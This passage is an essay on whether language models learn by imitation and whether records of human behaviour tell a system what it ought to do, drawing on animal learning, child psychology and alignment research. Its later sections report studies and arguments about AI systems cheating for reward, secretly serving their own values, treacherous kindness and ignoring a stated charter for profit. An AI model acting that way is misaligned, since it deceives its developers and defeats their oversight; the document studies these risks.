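They train the separate network by comparing two versions of the same language model. One has the document in its window, and the other has only the adapter. Training reduces

KL( P(answer | question, document) ‖ P with adapter(answer | question) )

where KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical.

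In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in a long text. Their small model has a window of about 8,000 tokens, but with an adapter it recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model's score with an adapter and without the passage was 82.5% of its score with the passage in its window.

*Internalizer* (2026) applies a similar method to a much larger model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. On documents of up to 4,096 tokens that the adapter-writing network had not seen in training, the model with an adapter predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly given the correct preceding tokens, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This measures recall of the text. The paper leaves testing whether the adapters improve accuracy on real tasks to future work.

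Doc-to-LoRA barely meets the literal wording of Byrnes's definition of a learning algorithm. It has a rule for changing the model's weights, later predictions improve, and the change lasts as long as someone keeps the adapter. But Byrnes also expects new learning to build on earlier learning, and to reach things nobody has shown the system. When a commenter brought up Doc-to-LoRA, Byrnes said it didn't qualify.

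The formula supports his view. The adapter gets a perfect score when the model behaves exactly as it would with the document in its context window, and training does not reward any better understanding than that. If the model can't understand a linear algebra textbook in its context window, the adapter will at best reproduce the same poor understanding. Doc-to-LoRA also splits long documents into chunks and converts each one separately, so it may convert a chapter on eigenvectors without using the chapter on matrices.

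A model could conceivably read one chapter, get an adapter from it, and then read the next chapter with the adapter in place, but Doc-to-LoRA did not test this. Byrnes accepts that a system that kept training itself on its own output would be a genuine continual learning algorithm, but he doesn't expect one built from language models to come up with useful new concepts. If one did, the learning would come from the program that updates the weights, and imitation would have supplied only the starting weights.

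Javed thinks a large language model could become a continual learner in roughly this way if it were trained with Sutton's methods from the beginning. He thinks adding them to a finished model would not work, because the methods have to learn how fast each weight should change. The new model could still start by learning from human text.

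## Do people and other animals learn by imitation?

Javed would let a system that keeps learning start from human text. Sutton is more doubtful about learning from human examples, partly because he sees nothing like it in nature. He told Patel that "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation", only processes for prediction and for trial and error. He also denied that animals do *supervised learning*, in which every training example comes with the correct output, and cited squirrels, which don't go to school, as an example.

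Patel had thought it obvious that children learn by imitation. Babies try to sound like their mothers, he said, and older children copy how their band hunts deer. Sutton asked about the first six months of life, when he sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes around with no examples to follow. An infant may want to make the same sound as her mother, but he thinks she has no targets for the actions that would produce it.

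Sutton's point about targets is a good one. Someone watching a face can see a tongue come out, but not the muscle commands that moved it. Psychologists call this the *correspondence problem*. *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, by Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, describes it as the problem of matching one's own movements to another person's. A language model doesn't have this problem, because the text it reads consists of the same tokens it has to produce. Nor does a car that learns to steer from recordings of a driver, since each recording includes the angle of the wheel. Animals rarely get examples like these, so Sutton is probably right that they don't do behaviour cloning. They could still learn from examples if they had another way to find the matching movements.

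### What Sutton concedes about seal hunting

Patel's main counterexample came from Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge. As Patel retold it, nobody in the Arctic could work out from scratch how to hunt a seal. A hunter has to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the food so that it doesn't poison anyone. Over many generations, people find a method that works, and each new hunter copies the elders, perhaps with small changes.

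Suppose a hunt has ten steps, with five ways of doing each, and the hunter learns only at the end whether it worked. Trying all 5¹⁰ combinations (about 9.8 million) at one a day would take about 27,000 years. Someone who copies a working method and changes one step at a time has only 40 variations to test.

Sutton agreed that imitation perhaps distinguishes people from many animals, but called it "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wants to know what enabled people, unlike squirrels, to go to the moon. Both accept that people imitate, but they disagree about how much of human intelligence imitation explains.

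Sutton also thinks machines will have less need to learn from people, because developers could copy what one digital system has learned into the next, while every child has to start from scratch. He expects this copying to save much more effort than human teaching would. But the first system would still have to learn a skill such as seal hunting before developers could copy it.

Patel has moved somewhat closer to Sutton's view. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he writes that cultural learning is more like imitation learning than like reinforcement learning from scratch, but that people learning from their culture don't literally predict the next token or collect a well-defined numerical reward. He suggests that supervised learning may resemble human cultural learning in the way that planes resemble birds.

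### Do newborns copy faces?

If babies could imitate from birth, that would be strong evidence that imitation is basic, at least in people. Meltzoff and Moore (1977), in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, reported that babies two to three weeks old could imitate. Psychologists had generally thought that babies didn't copy facial gestures until 8 to 12 months.

In the first experiment, six babies watched an adult push out his lips, open his mouth, stick out his tongue and move his fingers in sequence. Observers who saw only videos of the babies judged which gesture each baby was probably copying. They most often named a gesture when the baby had just seen it. However, the adult sometimes repeated a gesture in case the baby had not been watching, so he could have unknowingly stopped when the baby happened to match him.

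The second experiment used a pacifier to prevent this. Each of 12 babies sucked on it until the adult judged that the baby had watched the gesture for 15 seconds. The adult then returned to a blank expression and removed the pacifier, and a camera recorded the baby for 150 seconds. The babies stuck out their tongues more often after seeing the adult do so than after seeing an open mouth or before seeing any gesture, and they opened their mouths more often after seeing an open mouth.

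Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. They presented 11 displays, including happy and sad faces, hand movements, sounds, and a spoon poking out of a tube. The babies stuck out their tongues more in response to a protruding tongue than to seven of the other displays, but about as often in response to an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. None of the nine gestures was significantly more common at any age in response to its own display than to each of the others.

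The study also shows how a smaller experiment could have found imitation. When the researchers compared the tongue display only with the open mouth, as Meltzoff and Moore had done in their second experiment, they found a significant difference at one week and at nine weeks. When they compared it with the happy face instead, they found no significant difference at any age.

Meltzoff and twelve other researchers replied in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, listing 11 flaws in the study's design and reporting that its data showed babies copying the tongue gesture at all four ages. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls their analysis statistically liberal and post hoc. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues reported in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (2019) that 42 newborns up to three days old copied tongue,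 head and finger movements.

Davis and colleagues combined 336 results from 26 papers. On average, babies made the matching gesture more often, by 0.68 standard deviations, which is a fairly large effect. None of 13 differences in method explained why the studies disagreed, but the results varied with the research group that ran the study, and six of the sixteen groups consistently found imitation. There were also no small studies with large negative results to match those with large positive ones, a pattern that can arise when researchers don't publish their failures. Davis's team includes several of Oostenbroek's co-authors, so it isn't neutral, though it leaves open the possibility that newborns do imitate.

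The evidence somewhat favours Sutton's view, mainly because the study with the most comparisons found no imitation. Heyes (2016), in *Imitation*, concludes from that study that people learn to imitate rather than being born able to. Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that imitation may first appear at six to eight months, just after the period Sutton asked about.

Even if Meltzoff and Moore had been clearly proved right, it would not have helped Patel's case much. A baby who copies a tongue gesture can already stick out her tongue, so she hasn't learned a new skill. Meltzoff and Moore also suggest that the baby matches the gesture she saw by comparing it with the feeling of her own movement. That would solve the correspondence problem, which does not arise in supervised learning.

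### How a finch copies a song

Young male zebra finches learn a new skill from an example. They memorise an adult's song, typically by the time they are 35 days old, and then practise until their own song settles at about 90 days. *Correctness is its own reward* describes this practice as reinforcement learning in which the bird supplies its own reward by comparing what it hears itself sing with the song it remembers.

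Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, found a signal that birds could use to learn from their singing mistakes. They recorded 125 neurons in 26 singing birds, in a part of the brain that produces dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. To imitate a mistake, they played a short burst of sound over one syllable in a little under half of its repetitions. Of the 125 neurons, 17 responded. On average, these fired 75% less after a distorted syllable and 77% more when the syllable could have been distorted but wasn't.

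The second response is surprising, because an undistorted syllable is just the bird's normal song. It makes sense if the neurons signal a *prediction error*:

error = how well the syllable went − how well the bird expected it to go

Sutton's own methods use a related quantity, the change in an estimate. He told Patel that when a chess player takes a piece, her estimate of her chance of winning goes up, and this increase reinforces the move.

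Gadagkar and colleagues tested the idea on ten birds by distorting one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should expect 0.5 from the first syllable and 0.8 from the second.

| | Distorted half the time | Distorted a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error when clean | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Measured change in firing | +67% | +22% |
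| Predicted error when distorted | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Measured change in firing | −59% | −63% |

The increases fit the prediction well. The decreases were about the same for both syllables, although the formula predicts a larger decrease for the second. The researchers note that when animals work for food or juice, the responses of dopamine neurons also vary only weakly with the size of a disappointment.

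When the birds were silent and heard recordings of their own songs, these neurons responded no differently to distorted and clean versions, so the sounds themselves were not rewarding or unpleasant. The Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) explains that a singing bird compares its performance both with the song it is aiming for and with how well it has been singing lately.

*Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues, 2025) followed 25 syllables in six young birds that were still learning their songs. Dopamine rose when a bird sang a syllable closer to its eventual adult version than its last 11 attempts had been, and fell when it sang one further away. The rise was significant for 24 of the 25 syllables and the fall for all of them. Dopamine also predicted how the song would change over the next few hundred repetitions.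 The study measured dopamine in these birds but didn't manipulate it. Earlier experiments had triggered dopamine release in adults that already knew their songs, and this changed the pitch of their syllables.

The finches are a counterexample to Sutton's claim that animals have no "examples of desired behavior", since the adult's song is such an example. But they support his claim about targets, because a young bird can't tell from the song how to move the muscles it sings with. It has to sing and listen to the result.

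This is much like the learner at the river that earned a reward for matching other travellers, except that the finch gets a partial reward for coming close. So Patel's description of imitation as very short reinforcement learning fits a finch better than it fits a language model in pretraining. However, Kasdin and colleagues note that only a few groups of animals learn sounds this way. These groups include people but not Sutton's squirrels.

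### Knowing an act and choosing it

In 1965 the psychologist Albert Bandura showed children a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. The adult was then rewarded in one version, punished in another, and neither rewarded nor punished in a third. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, the children who saw the punishment were much less likely to copy the attack than the others. The experimenter then offered the children snacks and stickers for every act they could reproduce. Virtually all of them could do what the adult had done, whichever ending they had seen.

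The children who saw the punishment had learned the acts but chosen not to perform them. *Albert Bandura*, a page from the University of Texas at El Paso, adds that an observer may even learn *not* to imitate. A system trained to clone the adult's actions would learn to hit the doll whatever the ending, because the log loss on those actions doesn't depend on what happened afterwards. The children seem to have remembered the act and its result, then considered what they would gain by imitating it. This fits Byrnes's view that people imitate because they want to.

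Patel says the difference is one of order. In his account, evolution produced an agent that learns from rewards and can then choose when to imitate, while AI developers first made a pure imitator and then used reinforcement learning to give it goals. He admits it is possible that the developers' approach "won't work".

Bandura's third group of children saw no reward or punishment, yet they copied much more readily than the children who saw a punishment. They may have taken the film as a suggestion, or inferred from the lack of punishment that nobody minded. Either way, a child who sees no consequences may still draw a conclusion about how to behave.

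### When children copy useless steps

Children sometimes copy actions that plainly achieve nothing, which psychologists call *over-imitation*. In a 2005 experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick, including some unnecessary steps. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied these steps too. When it was transparent and the chimpanzees could see that the steps did nothing, they tended to leave them out, but the children kept copying them. Davis and colleagues cite this study as evidence that great apes usually try to get the same result as others and pay less attention to copying the exact actions.

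The chimpanzees' approach would be risky in Henrich's Arctic, even though it looks more sensible here. A step that keeps food from poisoning people may have no visible effect, so a learner who drops every step that seems useless may drop that one. Copying an unnecessary step usually wastes only a little time.

But caution can't be the whole explanation. A child who copies a step only in case it matters has no reason to mind if somebody else skips it. In *Why do children overimitate?* (2013), Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy found that three- and five-year-olds protested when a puppet left out the unnecessary steps. They were more likely to protest when the adult had presented the actions as a conventional activity than as a means to some result. This suggests that the children saw the steps as rules, like those of a game.

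Children can also infer a rule from a group's habits without being taught it. *So It Is, So It Shall Be* (2017), by Roberts, Gelman and Ho, describes two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who eat different kinds of berries. Children aged 4 to 13 disapproved of a Hibble who ate the Glerks' berries, even though this harmed nobody. The disapproval weakened with age, and it was based on what the group usually did rather than what one individual usually did.

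This is the closest the evidence comes to Sutton's "you should do what the person did". Young children seem to infer from a plain description of what a group does that people should do it. But older children heard the same description and disapproved less, so the listeners must have supplied at least part of the "should" themselves.

### Passing on knowledge and finding things out

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik argue in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023) that faithful copying is a good way to preserve what a culture already knows, but doesn't reveal whether that knowledge is true. They regard language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that is very good at passing on what people have already said. Children imitate too, but they also explore the world to find out how it works.

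In one test, children, adults and language models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and the language models of the time did so less often. This is weak evidence about later models, which may have been trained on the published answer.

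Experiments on exploration are more informative. Lampinen's passive agents and the language agents of Zhang, Chen and colleagues both found things out by trying actions and seeing what happened, so the contrast between transmission and truth-seeking doesn't fully separate machines from children. But researchers set up the exploration in both experiments, whereas the children in Yiu and colleagues' account explore without anyone arranging it.

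## Does a record of what people did tell a system what it should do?

The young children who disapproved of a Hibble for eating the Glerks' berries inferred what a group's members should do from what the group does. The Scottish philosopher David Hume objected to this step in the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, which appeared in 1740. He noticed that writers on morality start with statements about what is the case, then switch to what ought to be the case without explaining the change. He thought they should give a reason for it, because he couldn't see how an "ought" could follow from an "is" alone.

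A record of what people did implies what a system should do only when combined with another premise. "The doctor ordered a blood test" doesn't imply that anyone should order one for the next patient, unless one adds that people should do what this doctor does. When Sutton told Patel that a language model's training data implicitly suggests doing what the person did, he was in effect claiming that something supplies this premise.

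Many records include statements about what people ought to do, such as the laws, sermons and hospital handwashing rules in pretraining text. But in pretraining, these statements are only more examples of what people wrote, and a model lowers its log loss just as much by predicting a sermon against theft as by predicting a thief's memoir.

### One forecast, two uses

As with the doctors' blood tests, log loss measures how well a model predicts what people do, not whether they should do it. Suppose a bank has transcripts of a thousand calls in which a fraudster pretended to be from its security department. After the customer confirmed her name, the caller asked for her passcode in 600 calls, told her to move her savings to a "safe account" in 300, and hung up in 100. A model that fits these transcripts as well as possible assigns the three actions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and its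 average loss is 0.90.

The police could run this model during a suspicious call and warn the customer about what the caller will probably ask for next. A criminal could connect the same model to a speech program and use it to make the calls. Both would be using the same weights, trained with the same loss.

To choose an action deliberately, the police need something the forecast doesn't provide:

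value of action b = Σ P(o | s, b) × U(o)

Here s is the situation, o is a possible outcome, and U(o) is how good that outcome is for whoever is choosing. The records can help estimate the probabilities P. They don't determine U, which is high for the police when the customer keeps her savings and for the criminal when she loses them.

The criminal can skip this calculation if he only wants to copy the calls. The recorded fraudsters chose their words to get money, so a program that speaks the predicted words will tend to get money too. Imitation can therefore serve a purpose that nobody has stated, which may be part of what Sutton meant by "implicitly".

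### Where could an instruction come in?

Developers and users can supply the missing premise in several ways, and Sutton's word fits some of them better than others.

They can do it by choosing the records. If a hospital trains a system only on the files of its best doctors, it recommends what a doctor did by including the file. Such selection can work as a hidden reward, as it did when the engineer kept only the fast travellers. "Implicitly" fits these cases but not ordinary pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran a safety classifier over a 500-billion-token sample of Dolma 3, an open collection of pretraining text. The classifier rated documents containing 27.6 billion of these tokens, about 5.5%, as harmful. If including a text meant recommending what it describes, anyone who trained on this sample would be recommending what the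 harmful documents describe.

The decision to carry out the predictions matters more. A pretrained model produces probabilities, and another program draws tokens from them. That program can display the tokens as text on a screen or send them to a bank's payment system, where they may move money. Engineers who build such a system treat the records as a guide to conduct, usually without saying so. Sutton's "implicitly" fits this case best, but the engineers make the suggestion.

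A system that copies what people did may not do what a user wants. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of asking a model that has only been pretrained to name the largest island in Indonesia. It may continue with more trivia questions and a request to hand in the answer sheets, because a document containing that question might continue that way.

Later training introduces judgements about conduct much more explicitly, through ratings, automatic checks and chosen examples of good answers.

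A user can also put an explicit instruction in the prompt, such as "Warn the customer" or "Get her passcode," but its effect depends on the model's training. A pretrained model continues the instruction as text, so it predicts obedience only to the extent that people in similar records obeyed. If every clerk in a file who read "Do not pay this invoice" then paid it, a model trained on the file would predict payment after those words. Developers then train the model further so that following the user's instructions becomes the most probable continuation.

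### Copying without wanting to

Sutton described observation differently when he talked to Patel about children: "You see things that happen. You're not told what to do." If watching people doesn't tell a child what to do, it is hard to see why a record of the same people would tell a language model.

When a writer's next letter is "a", pretraining makes the model more likely to output "a" in the same context. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". He says nothing like it happens in people, who face the correspondence problem whenever they try to repeat what they hear. His explanation doesn't require the record to contain a suggestion in either case.

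Byrnes thinks people imitate because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A pretrained model doesn't make this distinction unless it is in the text.

Byrnes uses the example of a man called Ahmed standing in a queue to show what observation alone provides. An observer with no social instincts learns that Ahmed is standing there, that he gets an ice cream after a few minutes and that nobody minds. She also learns something about what he wants. Byrnes calls all of this "100% 'is', 0% 'ought'". It gives her a reason to join the queue only if she already likes ice cream. He compares this to seeing water go over a cliff, which doesn't make anyone want to jump. By default, he argues, an agent driven by reward has no more reason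 to copy Ahmed than to copy the water.

Knowing more about Ahmed's mind wouldn't change this. Hunters, for example, use what they know about an animal's wishes and fears to kill it. Most people predict Ahmed's behaviour and also react to it, perhaps with sympathy or mockery, because they care about fitting in and following norms. Byrnes thinks this is why the step from "people do this" to "I should do this" feels so natural that we forget it needs a motive.

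On this account, Sutton's "suggestion" is the wrong word for pretraining. A person can consider a suggestion and turn it down, but a pretrained model doesn't need to accept anything to copy it. The word doesn't fit an agent driven by reward either, because that agent can use the record as information for any purpose, as the police did with the fraudsters' calls.

Scott Alexander sees less of a difference between people and language models, arguing in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that the brain also learns largely by predicting what it will sense next. A child learns to add partly because addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". This is a good reply to the claim that a system trained by prediction cannot really know things, but it doesn't remove the difference Byrnes describes, because a child who expects to hear "six"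 still has to decide whether to say it.

Alexander also warns against confusing what a process selects for with what its products are trying to do. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but a monk can use the resulting brain to choose celibacy. Likewise, training a model to match what people wrote doesn't prove that the finished model aims to match people. He describes Anthropic research into how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. It found that the model tracks its position in the line along a spiral in six dimensions, and compares this with the line's length by a kind of rotation. This method gets the right answer without using anything like the rule "do what the writer did".

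### Is the predictor the same as the character?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes predicting people from being like them more sharply than Byrnes does. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he points out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, someone can pick the primes 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8633, 89, 97". The writer only has to multiply, but a model that has just read "8633" has to find its factors to predict what comes next. With large enough primes, nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time.

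A person makes errors without trying, but a model imitating that person has to predict which errors they will make. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows a man well enough to play him, mistakes included. She needn't be as prone to error as he is. By the same reasoning, a model can convincingly play a fraudster without wanting anyone's money, or a kind nurse without being kind.

One reader objected that the post draws a conclusion about the trained system from a point about the training task. Text prediction does reward abilities beyond those of the writers, but this doesn't show that a model contains an actress separate from her roles. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky is picturing human prediction, in which someone expects something and then decides what to do about it. He says a pretrained model makes no such decision between the forecast and the output.

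The fraud example fits both views. The same forecast can serve opposite ends, as one would expect of Yudkowsky's predictor, but people outside the model decide which end it serves. The disagreement matters more for interpreting a model's good behaviour. If Byrnes is right, friendly output from a pretrained model means roughly what friendliness means in the people it learned from, who rarely use it to hide bad intentions. If Yudkowsky is right, friendly output mainly shows that the model is good at predicting friendly people.

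### Can a system work out what people were trying to do?

A system might infer what people were trying to achieve and help them achieve it, instead of copying them. It would then get both U and P from the records. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer people's goals.

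They treat a person's behaviour as the product of two things, a reward R that represents what she wants, and a planner p that turns her wants into actions:

π = p(R)

An observer sees only the policy, π. If a traveller takes the slowest route in every town she visits, at least three explanations fit everything she does.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Long journeys | As well as possible | An even slower route |
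| Short journeys | As badly as possible | Being told to take the ferry |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed rule | Neither |

Watching her in more towns doesn't help, because all three explanations predict the same choice everywhere. This is true of any behaviour at all. For every planner p one can define an opposite planner, −p, which does with each reward what p would do with the reverse of that reward. Then

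(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so an observer can always reverse both what people want and how well they pursue it without changing a single predicted action.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this sort of problem, doesn't solve it. Any explanation of the traveller's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it. Adding "she wants nothing and follows this rule" to that information takes only a few more words. A true account of a person's values and all the ways she falls short of them is probably much longer.

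People still understand each other, because they assume that others are roughly sensible and want roughly the same things. They can also ask. If the traveller says she would rather have taken the ferry, most people would believe her. But her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and it shows what she wanted only if we assume that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is reasonable, and language models train on an enormous number of such statements, so the theorem doesn't make it hopeless to learn values from text. Somebody still has to supply a premise that the records can't, much as Hume said.

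An imitator does not distinguish a traveller's goals from her mistakes. If she took the slow route, it takes that route too, whether she loves long journeys or hates them and chose the route by mistake.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example of this ambiguity. Its model acts as a dispatcher who reads about five trading ships and picks one for a voyage. It can choose for profit or follow a charter of seven rules intended to make trade fairer. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, so the examples could not show which one was behind it.

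The researchers had earlier trained the model on 190 million tokens of invented documents about dispatchers, who followed the charter in one version and pursued profit in the other. They then tested the models on voyages where the two motives led to different choices. They also repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive.

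| Dispatchers in the earlier documents | Chose as they did, after ambiguous examples only | Chose as they did, after 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Pursued profit | 92% | 46% |

When the examples were consistent with more than one motive, the descriptions determined which one the model adopted. But a few examples that conflicted with the descriptions outweighed them, even though the descriptions were far longer. In conversation, both charter-trained models still knew the charter and said about equally often that they preferred following rules to making a profit. The small change in the examples therefore altered the model's behaviour but barely changed its stated view of what a dispatcher should do.

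### When descriptions of AI turn into conduct

Language models are also trained on text about AI systems, including stories in which these systems deceive their makers, and warnings from researchers that real ones might. The warnings are meant to prevent bad conduct. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such texts can cause a model to behave badly.

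The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each one on about 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text. One model got the ordinary mixture. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI using a list of banned terms, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two got the ordinary mixture plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

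The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. One answer was *misaligned*, meaning that an AI would pursue aims its developers didn't intend. For example, a model designing its successor could make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the current model's values. The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and recorded how often it chose the misaligned answer.

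| Training text | Questions related to the invented documents | Questions with no related documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is the better test, because the researchers had written thousands of documents for each question in the middle column, and a model could do well on those by drawing on a very similar story. The good examples helped just as much on questions without such a story. The bad examples raised misalignment by six percentage points on the related questions and not at all on the others, so the evidence that stories about bad AI produce bad AI is fairly weak. The effect of removing discussion of AI is stronger evidence that ordinary text has some influence of this kind.

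The difference between the models partly remained after all four went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. When the prompt then asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model that had read about misbehaving AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

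These documents did not have to state how the model ought to behave in order to affect its behaviour. Telling the model that it is an AI assistant makes descriptions of AI relevant to its next words, and the model then predicts what such an assistant would choose. This also goes beyond Sutton's remark, because no person or AI had done the things the documents describe.

Related experiments have found the same effect on narrower behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites one in which a model cheated more after training on documents that described language models as prone to cheating for reward, and less after training on documents with the opposite description.

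Tice and colleagues measured choices between two written options, which are much simpler than decisions in a long task. They trained only one model of each kind, so some differences could be due to chance, and they did not use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In another experiment, extra documents about good AI did not prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of unsafe example makes it behave badly in many other situations.

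Minder and colleagues added the missing "ought" directly to the text. They had another model insert a short first-person comment into about a tenth of the documents in their pretraining sample, assessing the preceding text against a set of principles called a constitution. They say the comment shows what the assistant values, while the document shows what the world is like. A special marker before each comment signalled the change of speaker, and the same marker later preceded the assistant's answers in conversations.

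Their larger models, with 3 billion weights, followed the constitution better when these comments appeared from the start of pretraining than when they appeared only near the end. They also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger one. Tice and colleagues found much less benefit from an early start. In their experiment, misalignment after later training was 13.2% with good examples throughout and 15.2% with good examples only in a short extra stage at the end. The two teams used different material and tests, so both results may be right.

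The comments had less effect when later training used ordinary answers that didn't match their voice. Minder and colleagues say later training has to make the assistant adopt that voice. A pretrained model can learn to predict what someone with good values would write, just as it learns to predict what a fraudster would write, but developers still have to train it to answer as the person with good values.

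### Is helpfulness inherited, and does later training wear it away?

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that current models are generally helpful and honest because pretraining turns observations of people into behaviour, so the models picked up human habits along with human abilities. He expects this human influence to weaken as developers rely more on training that rewards results.

To show how much of a model's ability comes from imitation, he imagines asking it for a difficult mathematical proof. He made up the following percentages to illustrate this, and they concern mathematical skill, not helpfulness.

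| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof (Byrnes's invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI ratings | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 30% |

Byrnes says imitation explains 99% of a model's competent behaviour. His figures imply that pretraining doubles the chance of success about 156 times, training on ratings 3.3 times and training on verifiable rewards 4.9 times, so pretraining accounts for about 95% of the doublings. But most of those 156 doublings only take the model from random characters to readable mathematics. Someone who needed a proof would care much more about the change from 1% to 30% that comes from verifiable rewards. The count shows that pretraining makes the later stages possible, but it is little help in predicting which stage will determine a model's behaviour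 when pretraining and later training favour different actions.

In his argument about helpfulness, Byrnes divides a model's possible behaviour into three kinds: kindness that lasts when circumstances change, kindness that lasts only until the model would gain from betrayal, and behaviour that is incoherent or unpleasant. He thinks pretraining produces much more lasting kindness than treacherous kindness, because most kindness in human text is sincere. Training on ratings removes the unpleasant behaviour but doesn't separate the two sorts of kindness, because they look the same to a rater. Training on verifiable rewards then selects for success by any means, which he expects to favour treachery.

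He presents this in pie charts without numbers, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that 90% of a model's kind behaviour is lasting and 10% is treacherous, a ratio of 9 to 1. In a crude model of selection, each round of training multiplies each part by how often it earns the reward. If raters approve of both equally, the ratio stays at 9 to 1 throughout training. If treacherous behaviour passes an automatic check twice as often, the ratio becomes 9 to 2, then 9 to 4, then 9 to 8, and after four rounds treachery is in the majority at 9 to 16. If the check catches cheating and treachery succeeds only half as often, treachery dies out.

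So the size of the initial advantage matters less than whether callous behaviour earns more reward during training. Byrnes partly accepts this. He says that early training environments had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and that developers will presumably fix them. He thinks the remaining problem is how much lasting kindness models lose for each gain in competence, and he doesn't know whether that loss can ever reach zero. As evidence that models have been losing kindness, he cites heavy users' reports that models trained with verifiable rewards lie and cheat more than earlier ones. Those reports could reflect the buggy environments as easily as a general tendency.

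Baines and colleagues come closer to a controlled test. They took a 26-billion-weight model that had been trained on documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, and trained it further on voyages where following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice. With supervised fine-tuning, the model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a comparison model that had not been trained on the documents. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit.

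This result fits Byrnes's expectation that training on outcomes weakens what a model learned from text, but it doesn't fit his mechanism very well. Following the charter didn't reduce the model's reward here, because both motives earned the same. Perhaps the model learned to pursue profit because "pick the cheapest" is easier to find by trial and error than seven rules. When the model could reason before choosing, reinforcement learning reduced charter-following only slightly. In some of its reasoning, the model quoted the charter word for word and then chose the profitable ship anyway.

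A made-up trading charter is also a poor proxy for honesty or kindness, which appear throughout human writing and not just in one batch of documents. Baines and colleagues cite other work in which some effects of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning. They found that the charter had a more reliable effect when later training demonstrated all of its rules. When the examples left out two of the seven rules, one model followed those two 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. Developers who want a model to stay honest may therefore have to keep demonstrating or rewarding honesty rather than rely on pretraining to preserve it.

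Byrnes's claim is strongest about systems that would learn far beyond anything people have written. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that an AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about a desired result. A system that made discoveries for centuries would have to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks only results could guide that choice, and that human text would influence the system less as its discoveries accumulated.

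A commenter replied that people also pursue results, and that social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. The commenter suggested that a model that had picked up something like those instincts by imitation could use them to decide what to learn next, and might then preserve them as it learned. Byrnes answered that this doesn't explain how the system would keep learning at all, and he doesn't think imitation can give it a way to do so. He was questioning whether such a system could exist, and didn't settle whether it would be kind if it did.

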